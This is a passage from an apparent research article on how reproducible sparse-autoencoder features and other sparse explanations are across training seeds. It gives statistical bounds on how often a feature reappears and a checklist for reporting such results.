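| Graph encoder, rules learned | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Graph encoder with experts, rules enforced | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Graph encoder with experts, rules learned | 0.50 | 0.63 |

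The types of information were capacity and demand, geometry, time windows, and everything else. "Rules enforced" means the software blocks any stop that would break a constraint. "Rules learned" means the network may choose such a stop during training but is penalized for it.

For four of the six designs, a dispatcher could rely on the type of information much more than on the named customer. But these rates are not corrected for chance agreement, which is more likely with only four types. If two networks each named geometry for 80% of decisions, they would agree at least 64% of the time even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The figure of 0.63 may therefore reflect no real agreement about individual decisions. Two networks are less likely to agree by chance on one customer out of as many as 50, so the rate of one half is stronger evidence of real agreement than it may seem.

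An explanation that repeats across seeds can still depend on the attribution method. For the attention encoder, one method gave most weight to capacity and demand, and another to time windows. Removing the top-ranked customer changed the decision about equally often for both methods, so this faithfulness test didn't show which account was right.

Afifi trained a new network from each seed, whereas the SAE studies held the language model fixed and retrained only the dictionary. Two route planners trained from different seeds may make the same decision for different reasons, in which case differing explanations would be correct.

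### What must repeat for each use

An engineer debugging one model wants to know why it fails on certain prompts. Changing the suspected feature has to have the same effect on that model across many examples of the failure and several wordings. The explanation can be as detailed as a single feature, even one that doesn't recur in another dictionary. If the first dictionary suggests no cause, it is still worth training a second with a different seed, because Paulo and Belrose conclude that any one run probably misses some interpretable features.

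**Steering.** An engineer who steers a model reuses the same saved direction, so it must work consistently on new prompts without unwanted side effects. This has to be tested directly, because interpretability scores predict steering success poorly. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the rank correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success was 0.06 for an ordinary SAE and 0.14 for one with a weight penalty. If the team later retrains the dictionary, it should test the matched feature again, since features with similar directions can have different effects.

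For a scientific claim about a model, the finding has to recur at the level of detail the researcher claims. The claim that the model has a feature for Wednesday requires that feature to recur, while the claim that the model represents the days of the week in a small subspace requires only the subspace to recur. The claim that the model plans a word in advance requires each dictionary to have features with that role, and changing those features must have similar effects. The researcher should vary the data order, dictionary size and type of SAE as well as the seed, because runs that share these choices may agree only because they share them. A claim about language models in general also has to be tested on other language models.

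Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring model uses applicants' nationality, and others must confirm it. Publishing the dictionary lets them check the calculation, but an independent confirmation should start from a new dictionary. The two auditors don't need to find the same features, but they must reach the same conclusion about nationality, using a rule they fixed before looking at the results. Both should also confirm the conclusion by intervening on the model.

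In an audit for rare and dangerous behaviour, keeping only the features that recur across seeds could discard the most important evidence. It is better to collect candidate features from several seeds and test each one directly on the model. If no dictionary contains a suspicious feature, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because every dictionary may have missed one.

### How many runs are enough

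Suppose a feature has reappearance probability $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance that it recurs in all of $n$ further runs is $p^n$. If it does recur in all of them, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is above the value for which this chance would be 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

With four runs this gives 0.47. A feature with a lower probability would recur in all four less than 5% of the time.

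| Further runs, with a match in every one | Reappearance probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

The first run, in which the analyst found the feature, doesn't count toward the total. Matches in 9 of 10 further runs support a lower bound of only 0.61 on the probability of a match, and a single miss raises the number of runs needed to support 0.95 from 59 to 93. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature "stable" if it matches in at least 91 of 95 runs, which supports a lower bound of only about 0.91 for a feature that just qualifies.

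The same arithmetic applies to features that fail to recur. If a feature is missing from one further run, we can conclude only that its probability of recurring is below 0.95, so the Supreme Court feature may be quite reproducible. If a feature were missing from all four of four further runs, we could conclude that the probability is below 0.53.

These bounds assume that the analyst chose the feature before seeing whether it recurred. If a dictionary has 1,000 features that each recur half the time, about 62 of them will recur in four out of four runs by luck, and an analyst who selects the "stable" ones afterwards will include them all. To avoid this, the analyst can choose features using one set of seeds and test them on another. Testing several features at once also takes more runs. For joint 95% confidence that 20 features each have a recurrence probability above 0.74, every one has to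 recur in 20 out of 20 runs, compared with 10 out of 10 for a single feature.

The result applies only to the factors that varied between runs. If every run used the same data in the same order, it applies only to changes in the starting weights.

Few teams can afford to train 59 extra dictionaries for a large model, and most don't need to. Debugging and steering may need no extra seeds. Four extra seeds are a reasonable start for a claim about one feature, as long as the report gives the bound of 0.47 and doesn't call the feature reliable. For stronger claims, it often makes more sense to test a group of features or the final conclusion. The same formula then bounds how often that group or conclusion recurs. A broader finding is more likely to recur in every run, but if it does, its bound is no better than a single feature's would be for the same number of runs.

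### What to report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting the stability of features across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Song and colleagues also ask for consistency broken down by how often features fire. Yu and Kumbier want analysts to record their judgement calls, with reasons and code. For a sparse explanation, that comes to:

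- **The claim**, and whether it concerns a single item, a group or a behaviour of the model.
- **The settings**, including the sparsity, the size of the pool and the explained variance or other measure of fit.
- **What varied between runs and what stayed fixed**, including any shared starting weights or data order.
- **The rule for a match**, with the score that chance would produce.
- **The counts**, such as "10 of 10 further seeds", and whether the analyst chose the item before or after seeing them.
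- **The interpretability score**, with the number and mix of test texts, the evaluator model and the score for a model with random weights.
- **The effect of intervening**, next to the effect of a suitable control.
- **What failed to recur**, and any equally good alternatives.

A report on a single feature could read: "The feature fires on country names in court citations, with a detection score of 0.87 on 200 balanced texts. We chose it from one SAE and then found a match, with a cosine above 0.7, in all 10 SAEs trained with new seeds and the same data order. We therefore have 95% confidence that the feature reappears in more than 74% of such SAEs. We haven't tested other dictionary sizes, or whether the model uses the feature when it answers legal questions."
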